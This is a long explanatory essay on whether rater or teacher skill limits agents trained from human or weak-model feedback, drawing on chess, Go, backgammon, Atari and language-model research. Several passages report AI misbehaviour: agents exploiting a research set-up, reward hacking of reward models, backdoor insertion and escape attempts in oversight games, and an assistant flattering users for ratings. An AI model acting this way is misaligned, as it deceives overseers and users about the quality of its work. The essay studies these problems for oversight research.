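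Such a network learns how often players choose each move. If it picks moves with the same frequencies, its expected result in a given position is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best of them. But lowering a setting called the temperature makes the network favour common moves. At a temperature of 1 it plays each move as often as the players did, and close to 0 it nearly always plays the most common one.

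If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders, the network blunders six times out of ten at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. That is the best move here, because only 10% of players choose each blunder.

In games against the chess program Stockfish, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at the lowest temperature. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder. The network still played below master level, choosing Stockfish's top move 30% of the time,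 up from 23% at a temperature of 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that voting works in two simple cases. In one, a single player knows the right move but sometimes plays at random. In the other, several players each know a different part of the game and guess elsewhere. Suppose there are three such players, each knows a different third of the game, and every position has ten legal moves. Each player alone is right 40% of the time. In any position, one player knows the right move and the other two each have a 10% chance of guessing it. The right move then gets 40% of the combined vote and every other move gets less than 7%, so the vote is always right.

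Voting makes a shared mistake worse, as it does with raters. If most players fall into the same trap, a network sampled at low temperature falls into it every time.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers suggest that its data were less varied, and they found that the range of moves played in common positions narrowed as the rating limit rose. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a plausible reason for this, which is that there are many more ways to be mediocre than to be excellent. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated one who makes random slips, while a 1500-rated player has gaps in understanding that others at that level share. However, the same pattern would appear if a network of this size, playing without seeing the board, couldn't get much beyond 1500.

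Copying better games can still make a large difference. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a newer network whose base version also learned chess purely by prediction. In 200 games against the network trained on players up to 1500, it won 163 and lost 7, an advantage of about 363 rating points. The older network's examples were weak, so a large gap was to be expected.

### Later tests of the idea

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea by training language models on texts by simulated experts. The texts covered a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places, and each expert was right about some of the facts and wrong about others. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer, and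 the other 80 give many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

The researchers programmed the experts in this test to err independently. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, and a vote then fails to correct them. They found that a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts came close to a perfect score, as long as they rarely wrote about facts they didn't know. A chess player can't skip the positions they don't understand, because the rules require a move in every position.

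The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each required facts from two different experts. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

An agent that copies a single teacher can even surpass it for a while, with no voting involved. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), two language models learned to match a teacher's choices in simulated household tasks. At their best, both solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7% of them. Early in training, the students picked up useful habits from their teachers faster than they lost their own. In one task, for example, a student had learned from its teacher to go to the microwave but still had its own habit of heating the apple there, which the teacher seldom did.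 The advantage can't last if the copying continues, because a perfect copy would share all the teacher's weaknesses.

Voting on moves can't produce a move that none of the players would consider. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their chess networks, whose success they attribute to removing errors and not to new ideas. An agent that learns from a reward by trial and error doesn't have this limit. It can keep any action that increases its reward, as the Q\*bert agent did when it began luring its enemy off the pyramid.

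## Does a more skilled rater train a better agent?

A rater can be skilled in at least three ways: by playing well, by recognising good play, and by judging consistently. A person can have one of these skills without the others. For example, someone may know which bowling throw is best but rarely manage it, and someone else may consistently apply the same mistaken rule to every clip.

When the result of an action is easy to see, playing well seems to be the least important of a rater's skills. In Atari Bowling, most trainers produced an agent that outscored them. But nine trainers who bowled two games each are too few to show whether better bowlers train better agents.

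A rater's ability to recognise good play probably matters more than their own skill at the game. The contractors who rated Breakout could see the ball and the bricks, but they misjudged how much each event was worth.

Consistency mainly saves labels. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a method called Advise, in which a trainer marks single actions as right or wrong. If the trainer is correct with probability C, and an action has collected *n* more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, Advise gives the action a probability of

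Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ).

If a trainer is correct 80% of the time, a lead of three marks has a 98.5% chance of being correct. If the trainer is correct only 60% of the time, it takes a lead of about ten to reach a similar probability. More labels can therefore make up for inconsistency.

The obvious experiment is to have weak, average and strong players judge the same clips, then compare the agents trained on their labels. None of the Atari studies with human raters did this, and most don't report how well their raters played. The evidence on skill comes mainly from experiments in which an AI model replaces the human rater, because researchers can choose how weak to make the model.

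### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest early test in a game. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the person. The task was to find the best next move in chess puzzles from Lichess. The researchers trained the small model on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers. It then answered another 50,000, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a larger model on those answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers.

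The small model supplied moves rather than comparing clips, so this experiment tests how much a teacher's weak play limits a student. A teacher who only had to recognise a good move might limit the student less.

To measure the result, Burns and colleagues calculate the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

The share of the gap that the student recovers is 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. The chess results appear only as curves, but a smaller experiment on recognising images gives exact numbers. The teacher got 56.6% of the images right, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

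In chess, the share was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. With the same teacher, it fell as the student got larger, whereas on language tasks it rose. Some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model without this training. Their earlier training data had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so they could already play some good chess, and training with a bad teacher could make them play worse.

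When the small model taught a somewhat larger one, which then taught an even larger one, scores kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off as they had with direct teaching.

Burns and colleagues also trained models only on easy puzzles, with answers that were always correct. These models did well on the test as a whole, even when no training puzzle was rated above 800. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, however, they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse. A rater who is reliable only about easy cases may therefore be good enough to teach ordinary play but not the hardest decisions.

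### Why equally accurate teachers differ

How good a student becomes depends on the kind of mistakes its teacher makes as well as how many, because some mistakes are easier to learn than others. In one experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues built the teacher from some of the features the student used, so the student could reproduce its mistakes. The student hardly improved on this teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the teacher's error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made copying trivial. On average, the share of the gap that the student recovered between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

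*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) mathematically analyzes a simple student that learns by a linear method. In the basic case, the student's error consists of the error that would remain even with correct labels and the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

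The same distinction applies to raters of video clips. If a rater tends to choose the clip on the left, and the program places the clips at random, the reward model can't learn this habit because it never receives the clip's position. But if a rater overvalues returns, the model can easily learn to do the same, since returns are visible in the frames. The rater who overvalues returns may agree with the game score more often than the one who favors the left and still train a worse agent. In a simulation by Li and Cai, a teacher's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.34 with its value to the student when its mistakes had a pattern, and 0.70 when they had none. They did not test human raters or establish how often this happens in practice.

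A teacher can also help by knowing different things from the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. If the student only copied its teacher, it would stop at 70%, but it can combine the teacher's knowledge with its own.

A student can lose its advantage over a weak teacher if it trains on too many of the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments with language models in which adding examples eventually erased the student's gains, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified case that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level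 set by its teacher's bias. They also tested hundreds of partly trained language models and found that a model could surpass its teacher only after enough pre-training.

### Chess again, with a much worse teacher

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a similar chess experiment with newer models from two families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the last column applies the formula of Burns and colleagues to the unfiltered labels.

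| Teacher and its score | Student | Teacher's labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5 | OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 35% |
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5 | OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9 | Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9 | Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 89% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9 | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% |

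Uzunoğlu and colleagues report higher percentages for most of these results because they measure progress from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

The OLMo2 students recovered a little over a third of the gap, but the Qwen3 results are more surprising. A teacher that solved only 7% of the puzzles trained a student that solved 38%, and larger students recovered a larger share of the gap, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues had seen. This may be partly because every student scored zero before training in this set-up. A student that already knew some chess but not the answer format could learn the format even from bad moves. Training on correct labels also took the Qwen3 students to only 36% to 40%, compared with 53% to 55% for the OLMo2 students, so the Qwen3 students trained on the teacher's labels had a lower score to match.

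The filter is a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct. It is trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the method still needs some correct labels. About 95% of the labels it kept from Qwen3-0.6B were correct, and the largest student did better when trained on them than when trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. Most of this gain came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers replaced the remaining wrong answers with the official solutions, the student's score barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.6%.

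With the filter in place, a better teacher helped little. Replacing the teacher with the much larger Qwen3-8B raised the 14B student's score only from 44.1% to 46.1%. Using a chain of increasingly large students, each teaching the next, raised it to 48.2%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the teacher's skill more directly, using competition mathematics. They trained the same 8B student by reinforcement learning with three teachers, which solved about 4%, 11% and 19% of the problems. Without any filter, the student rose from 18.9% to 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8% respectively. Correct labels would have taken it to between 27% and 29%. The best teacher was more than four times as accurate as the worst, but its student did less than a percentage point better. The student apparently needed little from its teacher beyond a chance to practise what it could nearly do already.

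The training method can also matter more than the teacher. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week trying established methods on one weak and one strong Qwen model, and recovered 23% of the performance gap between them. A team of Claude agents then spent five more days on the same pair and recovered 97%. However, Anthropic reports that the agents exploited the set-up in unexpected ways, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production.

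### How the odds change as the gap widens

A rater may also face an agent that has something to gain from a wrong verdict. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often an AI overseer succeeds against such an opponent. They let language models of different strengths play both roles in several games and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is then

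1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 36% when it is 100 points behind, 24% when it is 200 behind, and 9% when it is 400 behind.

These ratings measure skill in one role of one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted a curve with three parts. Below some general rating *g*₁, a model can't really play the role, and its rating there stays at a minimum, E₁. Above *g*₁, the rating for the role rises along a straight line,

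E = E₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁),

where *g* is the model's general rating and α is the slope. Above a second threshold, *g*₂, further ability makes no difference. Engels and colleagues found all three parts in a simple counting game, in which the strongest models had discovered the perfect strategy and couldn't improve on it.

The curve may explain why more skill helps some raters and not others. Almost anyone can count fallen bowling pins, so most Bowling raters are probably already on the upper flat part, where more skill doesn't help. A beginner judging a chess master's subtle move may be on the lower flat part, where a little more skill doesn't help either.

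The slope determines how quickly an overseer falls behind. Suppose an overseer and its opponent start with equal ratings in a game, and the opponent then gains 200 points of general ability while the overseer stays the same. If the opponent's slope is 1, the overseer's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. With a slope of 0.25 it drops only to 43%, and with a slope of 0 it doesn't change.

Engels and colleagues found quite different slopes in their four main games:

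- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, but the villagers, who act as overseers, improved faster.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers. Better judges won more often, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On one of the four sets of questions, neither side improved much.
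- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects it. General ability helped the first model a lot and the inspector very little. However, the stronger models gained mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, and inspectors caught the working ones about as often as before.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. Better monitors won more often, while the other side's ability made little difference.

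Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each model checking a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. With a total gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. All four figures are extrapolations, because the strongest model in the experiments was only 274 points above the weakest. The researchers tested whether overseers reached the right verdict, but did not train an agent on those verdicts.

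### Choosing which rater to ask

In a group of raters, the best judge of one clip may be a poor judge of the next. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that standard methods treat all raters as a single person and so can't take advantage of such differences. They add a reliability factor, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P = exp(β*a*) / (exp(β*a*) + exp(β*b*)).

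Here *a* and *b* are the total rewards of the two clips, and β depends on both the rater and the pair. If the better clip's total reward is higher by 1, a rater with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time, one with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 does little better than guessing.

One study simulated four raters, each reliable about a different range of situations, and trained agents with PEBBLE, the method that had performed so badly in Button Press when raters made random mistakes. The walking robot scored an average of 259 over five runs when the program asked a random rater about each pair, and 890 when it asked the most reliable rater. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the score rose from 396 to 756, but results varied so much between runs that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

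Some pairs of clips fall outside every rater's expertise. In Breakout, one rater might understand tunnel play and another ordinary returns, and neither could say which is better. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by pairing similar clips. This raised the walking robot's score from 890 to 950 but lowered the balancing task's score from 756 to 580, possibly because very similar clips give the reward model little information. A compromise that also favored pairs the reward model was uncertain about scored 939 in walking and 794 in balancing.

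In these simulations the program knew how reliable each rater was. With real people it would have to estimate this, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman's first attempts suggested that doing so is hard. One long-established approach is to trust raters who tend to agree with the others. But Li and Cai, who describe a student learning from teachers, show that disagreements reveal only how the teachers differ, not which mistakes they share, and that shared mistakes can change which teacher the student should trust. In one of their examples, each of two teachers gives exactly the same answers in two possible worlds. The student should give the first teacher five eighths of the weight in one world and three eighths in the other, but it cannot work out which world it is in from any amount of unlabelled data.

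A small set of trusted labels solves this problem in their model. With *m* teachers and *n* trusted labels, the expected loss from weighting the teachers badly falls roughly as (*m* − 1)/*n*. For the same expected loss, four teachers need about three times as many trusted labels as two, however complicated the task is. The game score could supply those labels in Atari, but a task without a score would need someone who knows the right answers.

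### When experts disagree

Experts are the natural source of trusted labels, provided that they agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree by having three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental-health problems. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including possible harm, empathy and how clearly the reply stated the AI's limits. They had detailed written criteria and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

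The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. For all factors combined it was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from disagreement and error. Averaging their scores raised this to 0.525, which counts as fair. Disagreement was among the highest for replies about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage.

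The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. On this factor a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Interviews showed that two of the psychiatrists had understood the question but held different standards. One gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and recommended professional help.

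Part of this disagreement might disappear if experts compared replies instead of scoring them. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for stating the AI's limits. Both measures count such strictness as disagreement, but it wouldn't affect a comparison, because a rater who marks everything one point lower still ranks any two replies in the same order. However, a rater who gives nearly every reply the same score would mostly call ties. The psychiatrists also differed in what they valued. The correlation between scores for empathy and scores for stating the AI's limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another.

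Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of experts' ratings may not match any expert's judgment. Suppose one expert rates an AI's reply to a patient 4 because it recommends a doctor, and another rates it 2 because it doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. A model trained on the average learns that the reply deserves a 3, which neither expert believes. Chess experts who disagree about a move can play the game out or consult a stronger program, but a reply's effects on a patient may take months to appear, and the raters never see them.

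## Could human judgments have trained a superhuman Go player?

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned partly from the results of its games. Karpathy (2024) argues in *RLHF is just barely RL* that AlphaGo would have played much worse if it had learned from human judgments instead of game results.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, imagines showing raters two board positions at a time and asking which they like better. About 100,000 answers would be used to train a reward model, and the Go program would learn to maximise that model's score. At 750 comparisons an hour, collecting the answers would take about 133 hours, so the amount of labour isn't the problem.

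One problem is that raters may like a position that doesn't lead to a win. Karpathy thinks it's a much worse problem that the program would soon find strange boards, unlike any the raters had seen, that the reward model happened to score highly. In Atari, fresh labels corrected this kind of reward hacking because raters could see that the agent was no longer achieving anything. But an amateur looking at a strange Go board with a hundred moves left may have no idea who is ahead.

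Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue more generally in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on expert "prejudgement" usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance. Prejudgement is their word for an expert's verdict on an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They write that an agent trained on such verdicts can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

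Suppose an unfamiliar move wins 55% of games and the standard move wins 50%, but raters prefer the position after the standard move 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that 80% into a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of the worse move.

### Move 37

AlphaGo made the best-known move of this kind in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its 37th move placed a black stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, was watching and first thought the move rather odd, then called it beautiful, according to a Wired article quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016). He had never seen a human play it. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

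That figure estimates how likely people were to play the move, not whether they would approve of it, and Fan Hui did come to approve. A rater who spent only three to five seconds on the position, as the Atari contractors did on each clip, would probably have recorded their first impression. The move is therefore good evidence against relying on quick judgments, but weaker evidence against relying on careful ones. People can also find moves this unusual. Google gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

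AlphaGo could choose a move that people would rarely play because it didn't rely only on human habits. One neural network, trained first on expert games, suggested moves. Another, trained on the results of AlphaGo's games against itself, estimated who would win. AlphaGo used both to search through possible continuations, so it could choose an unlikely move if that move led to positions with a high estimated chance of winning.

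Even experienced observers couldn't always tell whether AlphaGo's moves were good. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a diary of the match, describes an early move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been an effective new idea. AlphaGo won that game after 280 moves.

### Learning without human games

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result. The program then tries out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and usually arrives at a better choice than the network's first suggestion. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Apart from a small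 term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*,

where π is the probability that the search gave each move, and the sum runs over all moves. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner. The second teaches it to suggest the moves that the search preferred, which makes the next search stronger. The program's only outside information about good play is who won.

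AlphaGo Zero started from random play and generated 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Much of this margin came from a better network design. Silver and colleagues credit one design change with over 600 Elo points and another with about 600 more. The older version had also learned partly from the results of games, so the score doesn't measure how much using human games held it back.

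Two other comparisons are more relevant. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of expert players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used hand-made descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain the whole difference.

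Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It started from human play but surpassed it because it went on to learn from the results of its games. These programs show that an agent can become superhuman by learning from results, and that copying human moves works less well. But none of them learned from raters, so they don't show whether human judgments could have trained a superhuman player.

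### An older test in backgammon

Backgammon comes closer to Karpathy's thought experiment. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), Tesauro trained a neural network on an expert's judgments of which of two alternatives was better. His later program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features that expressed experts' concepts. It reached a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

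The next program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that after each move, the program adjusted its previous estimate of the outcome towards its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, information about the result spread back to earlier positions.

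After 200,000 games, a version of TD-Gammon given only the raw board was about as good as Neurogammon. With Neurogammon's features added, TD-Gammon, which learned from the results of games, became much stronger than Neurogammon. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. The comparison between the programs is imperfect, because Neurogammon learned from the moves experts had chosen and the later versions of TD-Gammon also searched ahead.

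Tesauro also notes that backgammon experts once agreed almost unanimously on many beliefs that they later rejected just as firmly. Robertie thought TD-Gammon had improved on top players' usual play in at least a few cases.

Human judgments of positions can train or guide a player beyond human level if the player also looks far enough ahead, as happened in chess. People had designed most of the rules that Deep Blue used to evaluate positions when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A person who can't judge a complicated position may easily judge the one reached ten moves later, when one side has lost a piece, and a search can use that later judgment to choose the earlier move. If the search reaches the end of the game, it can use the result and needs no human judgment.

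In Go, however, programs that combined search with hand-made knowledge had reached only a strong amateur level before AlphaGo. Human judgments combined with modern search might have done better, but no published experiment in this debate shows that they would have produced a player stronger than Lee Sedol.

### Asking only who won

A beginner who can't evaluate a single move can still say who won a finished game, and AlphaGo Zero needs no other judgment. Suppose people supply *z* and name the wrong winner with probability *e*. The average label for a game whose true result is *z* is then

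(1 − *e*)*z* − *ez* = (1 − 2*e*)*z*.

With 5% errors, a position whose true value is 0.6 is estimated at 0.54 after enough games. Every other value shrinks by the same factor, so the best move still has the highest value.

Consistent mistakes could still change which move looks best. Human players normally stop when both consider the outcome clear, then agree which remaining stones are "dead", meaning their owner couldn't have saved them. A beginner may misjudge the same kinds of stones every time. AlphaGo Zero avoided this in training by using Tromp–Taylor scoring, which counts every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area belongs to a colour if it touches only stones of that colour. Raters who followed this rule would only have to count, but the players would have to capture dead stones before stopping.

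The games would also have to be played to the end, because a beginner can't verify a resignation in the middle of a game. AlphaGo Zero saved computing time by resigning games it had clearly lost, except for a randomly chosen 10% that it played out to check for mistaken resignations. Human judgments would therefore require more computing as well as more labour.

### The cost of five million verdicts

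At 750 judgments an hour, judging all 4.9 million games would take about 6,500 hours, or a little over three years of full-time work for one person. At the US minimum wage, the work would cost about $47,000. AlphaGo Zero produced about 68,000 games an hour, so keeping up would require 91 people at a time, working around the clock.

That rate comes from glancing at Atari clips, and it allows less than five seconds per judgment. Counting the score on a Go board takes longer. At two minutes a board, the same job would take about 163,000 hours, and nearly 2,300 people would have to work at the same time to keep up.

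A reward model can learn the scoring rule from a sample of games, so people don't need to judge every one. Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk built a system that learned from labelled game records which stones were alive or dead (*Learning to Score Final Positions in the Game of Go*). It scored 98.9% of final positions correctly and detected nearly all the positions it got wrong. If 10,000 labelled boards were enough for such a system, people could score them in about 330 hours.

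The remaining 1.1% could still be a problem, because an agent trained on the model's outputs may learn to produce boards that the model scores wrongly. If the rate stayed at 1.1%, the model would score about 54,000 of 4.9 million boards wrongly, and people could recount those in 1,800 hours. The rate might rise as the agent got better at exploiting the model, but people could always settle a disputed board by counting it. They have no comparable way to check whether a position in the middle of a game favours Black.

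A programmer can write the scoring rule for Go in a few lines, so nobody needs to collect these labels. The calculation matters for tasks that have no such rule, like cleaning a table.

### The Atari clip between a move and a result

The game determines whether a 1.7-second Atari clip is long enough to show a result. A clip of Pong can show a player winning a whole point. A clip of Breakout can show a brick breaking, but not whether a half-finished tunnel will succeed. Raters therefore judged small actions by their results, but judged longer strategies before seeing how they turned out.

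Longer clips show more consequences, and each comparison between them provides more information. Christiano and colleagues found that in simulated robot tasks, single frames would have needed many more comparisons than clips to reach the same performance. They tested this only on the robot tasks because their Atari reward model needed several consecutive frames.

Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average. The tasks were different, so we can't infer much from this about how useful each answer was.

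Information theory gives a rough idea of the trade-off. A choice between two equally likely options contains at most one bit of information. If the rater is right 90% of the time, it contains

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits.

A rater who makes 750 comparisons an hour provides about 400 bits. A rater who instead watches two complete games of two minutes each before every comparison can make at most 15 an hour, which provides at most 15 bits even if every answer is correct. The longer viewing time cuts the number of answers by a factor of 50, while greater reliability can't quite double the information in each one.

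However, the 400 bits may not be the information the agent needs. In Breakout, thousands of accurate reports that raters like to see the ball returned won't teach an agent whether a tunnel is worth digging. A clip that showed a dropped ball, the restart and the next hit would at least have let raters judge the whole exchange. Brown and colleagues had crowd workers rank complete games, and 59 pairs were enough to train a much better agent than thousands of short clips had produced, although that agent also used a different learning method.

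Short clips are therefore more efficient when the events in them are reliably connected to the goal. When that connection is doubtful, comparing a few complete games can reveal mistakes that raters would keep making with short clips, however many they compared.

### Goals without a final score

Silver and Sutton still see a place for people in training. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives what they call a grounded reward, because the report concerns the cake's effect. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good makes a prejudgement. The person eating the cake doesn't need to be good at baking, just as a person counting the score on a finished Go board doesn't need to be good at Go.

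Many useful tasks, though, have no outcome as clear as winning a game. Karpathy asks what the objective reward would be for summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software. Human comparisons still help with such tasks, because someone who would struggle to write a poem about paperclips can often pick the best of several.

A person can report whether a joke was funny, which makes the reaction a kind of result. A summary is harder to judge this way. The reader may like it because they don't know what it left out, and checking would mean reading the article. Automatically checked rewards now cover some language model tasks, especially in mathematics and programming. But The Decoder reports that Karpathy still didn't seem to consider the underlying problem solved as reasoning models advanced.

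Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents didn't move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They propose a neural network that selects measurements and combines them into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network if it was rewarding the wrong things.

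One difficulty with this proposal is that results can be slow to arrive. AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million games in three days, while a fitness assistant may wait months to find out whether one plan worked. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could learn to predict the consequences of their actions and plan with those predictions. An agent would then depend on its predictions until the real results came in, and prediction errors could mislead it in the same way as errors in a reward model.

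Some replies accept the call for agents that learn from experience but question the reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) supports the general direction and describes static datasets as records of the past. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also expects powerful agents of this kind, but strongly disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare.

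User satisfaction is a weak point because an agent may be able to influence it without doing the job well. A fitness assistant could lower its user's expectations, flatter them or press them for a good rating. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could not have changed the count of stones on the board by pleasing a spectator.

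## Does the same limit appear in language models?

Rater error limits language models in much the same way as it limits game-playing agents, but it is harder to detect. The training is the same, except that raters compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. In Breakout, the game's score showed that raters had overvalued returning the ball. A conversation has no score, so an answer that raters wrongly prefer looks the same in the data as one they rightly prefer.

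The usual method for language models also collects all its comparisons before reinforcement learning starts, whereas the Atari raters kept judging new clips. When Ibarz and colleagues froze their reward models, new agents learned to exploit them. Language model training guards against this with a penalty. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, the model maximises

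average reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β leaves the model little room to exploit errors, but also little room to improve.

A language model has also learned a great deal from text before any rater sees its answers. Lambert thinks it is still hard to say what human feedback adds, but finds the most compelling explanation to be that it changes style, for example by making the tone warmer and more supportive. Most people can judge tone, but they are much less able to judge whether a program works or a medical claim is true, so their mistakes are likely to matter more when they rate answers for correctness.

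### How often raters agree

Without a score, researchers often measure how often two raters pick the same answer. Suppose two raters have the same preferences, and each independently records the wrong choice with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

This rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)², which is the fraction of their value that labels keep when a random share *e* of them are wrong. If raters agree 80% of the time, their labels are therefore worth about 60% as much as flawless ones. Human labels in Atari were often worth about that much too.

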